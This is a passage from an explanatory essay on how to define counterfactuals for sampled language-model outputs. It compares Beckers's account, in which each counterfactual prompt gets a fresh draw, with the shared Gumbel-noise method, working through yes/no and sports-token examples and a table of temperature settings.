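Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rejects the idea that there is a hidden noise value to hold fixed while the prompt changes. On this account, the model is irreducibly random. To find out what it would have said to a different prompt, we should run it on that prompt, because the original answer gives no information about how it would respond to any other.

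Beckers doesn't deny that computers generate random numbers by fixed rules, so one could trace those rules to find exactly what a particular program would have done. But the result might depend on when the program ran, if it used the clock to seed its random numbers. The counterfactual answer to a prompt could then differ between Tuesday and Wednesday, which is not what people want to know about a model. Beckers argues that Ravfogel's and Chatzi's groups don't follow the real program either, since they replace its sampler with their own and treat the result as the same model.

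This account is much easier to apply. Anyone can give ChatGPT a second prompt, as in the prompt-editing experiments described earlier, but only someone with access to the logits can infer Gumbel noise. Beckers also argues that stability is a bias that is unhelpful for some purposes. A method that favours similar answers makes it harder for a researcher to find a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer.

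The two accounts differ most clearly in one of Beckers's examples. A model answers either of two prompts with a number from 1 to 1,000, each equally likely. It receives one prompt and answers 1. With shared Gumbel noise, it would certainly have answered 1 to the other prompt too. According to Beckers, the chance of that was only 1 in 1,000.

In another example, three outcomes have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, and the second occurs. A different input would have made the second outcome impossible and given the others 40 and 60 percent. Beckers keeps these figures, but the Gumbel method changes them to 35 and 65. Beckers sees nothing in the observation that justifies this shift, but it follows from the Gumbel assumption, so the objection is really to that assumption. Both remaining outcomes lost the first draw, which makes very large noise values less likely for them and gives the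 difference in their logits more influence.

Beckers adds stability without hidden noise by excluding every answer that would violate stability and sampling again from the rest. Suppose a changed prompt moves the logits of "yes" and "no" from 1 and 0 to 0.5 and 0, as the changed weight did. After an original "yes", neither answer is excluded, and "no" has its usual 38 percent chance. After an original "no", the rule excludes "yes". Over 1,000 occasions, this gives 276 + 269 = 545 counterfactual "no" answers, although the model answers "no" to the new prompt only 378 times. This mismatch with the model's behavior is not a contradiction, because Beckers presents such rules as deliberate biases for particular tasks.

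Beckers develops the account only for changed prompts and leaves changed parameters to future work, but extending it isn't straightforward. Rotating the residual stream changes nearly every weight but none of the logits, so with shared noise the answer stays the same. In Beckers's framework, an outcome keeps its actual value only if everything it directly depends on keeps its value too. If the token depends directly on the weights, the rotation requires a fresh draw, and a "yes" might have been a "no" even though the logits are unchanged. If the token depends on the weights only through the logits, the "yes" stays. But then changing a logit by one billionth would also require a fresh draw, raising the probability of "no" from 0 to 27 percent.

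*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) suggests that which sources of randomness to keep fixed depends on the question. Its example is a friend who took a tablet for a headache and might have taken one with a different dose. The headache would have been just as severe to begin with, so its initial severity should stay fixed. The tablets also vary a little in how much of the drug they contain, and there is little reason to think a different tablet would have varied in the same way. Pearl's definition of a counterfactual requires keeping every source of randomness fixed, which takes much stronger assumptions.

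### Explaining an unlikely answer

Whether to keep the noise matters most when a model gives a rare answer. The imaginary model with logits of 14 for "basketball", 12 for "baseball" and 11 for "football" says "baseball" about one time in nine. Its parameters explain why "baseball" had a probability of 11 percent. On the Gumbel account, "baseball" came up this time because its noise happened to exceed the noise for "basketball" by more than 2, while on Beckers's account there is no further reason.

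Suppose a change lowers the logit of "baseball" from 12 to 11.5, reducing its probability from 11.4 to 7.3 percent. With the same noise, every draw that gives "baseball" after the change also gave it before. The probability that the model would still have produced "baseball" is therefore 7.3 / 11.4, or about 64 percent. With fresh noise, it is 7.3 percent.

Pearl's note mentions the test that civil courts use to decide whether someone caused an injury. More likely than not, the injury would not have happened without what the person did. For the model, the test is whether "baseball" would probably have been avoided if the logit had been 11.5. The higher logit fails this test with the same noise, where the probability is 36 percent, and passes with fresh noise, where it is 93 percent. But most of that 93 percent comes from the fresh noise, because rerunning the original model unchanged would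 have avoided "baseball" 89 percent of the time.

Shared noise therefore seems the better choice for attributing a mistake to a particular weight, because it doesn't attribute to the weight change a difference that another random draw would have produced anyway. It requires an assumption about the sampler that nobody can check from the model's answers. The choice doesn't matter for estimating how often a changed model will make a mistake.

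### When sampling is switched off

Most chatbot software divides the logits by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities. Low temperatures make the most likely token even more likely, and at a temperature of zero the software picks the token with the largest logit. The table repeats the yes/no example at several temperatures and gives the probability that the answer is "no" after the change, given that it was originally "yes".

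| Temperature | Same noise (%) | Fresh noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 37.8 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 | 26.9 |
| 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

At zero the two columns agree, because there is no noise to keep or replace. The answer is "yes" both before and after the change, since 0.5 is still larger than 0. Beckers proves that the two kinds of causal model are equivalent in this case. It is also one of the exceptions Bareinboim and colleagues allow, in which experiments can settle a counterfactual. Running the changed model on the same prompt shows what it would have said, provided that the software is deterministic, which Beckers says holds at least approximately.

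Likewise, neither account of chance is relevant to measurements taken before sampling. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B changes the logits for a given prompt by a definite amount, and so does patching in the experiments on the Jordan prompt.

Switching sampling off doesn't help explain an answer a model has already given at a higher temperature. At temperature zero, the imaginary model always says "basketball", so a researcher who reruns it at that setting to investigate why it said "baseball" will never get that answer. Chatzi and colleagues also cite evidence that language models perform worse when they must choose tokens deterministically.
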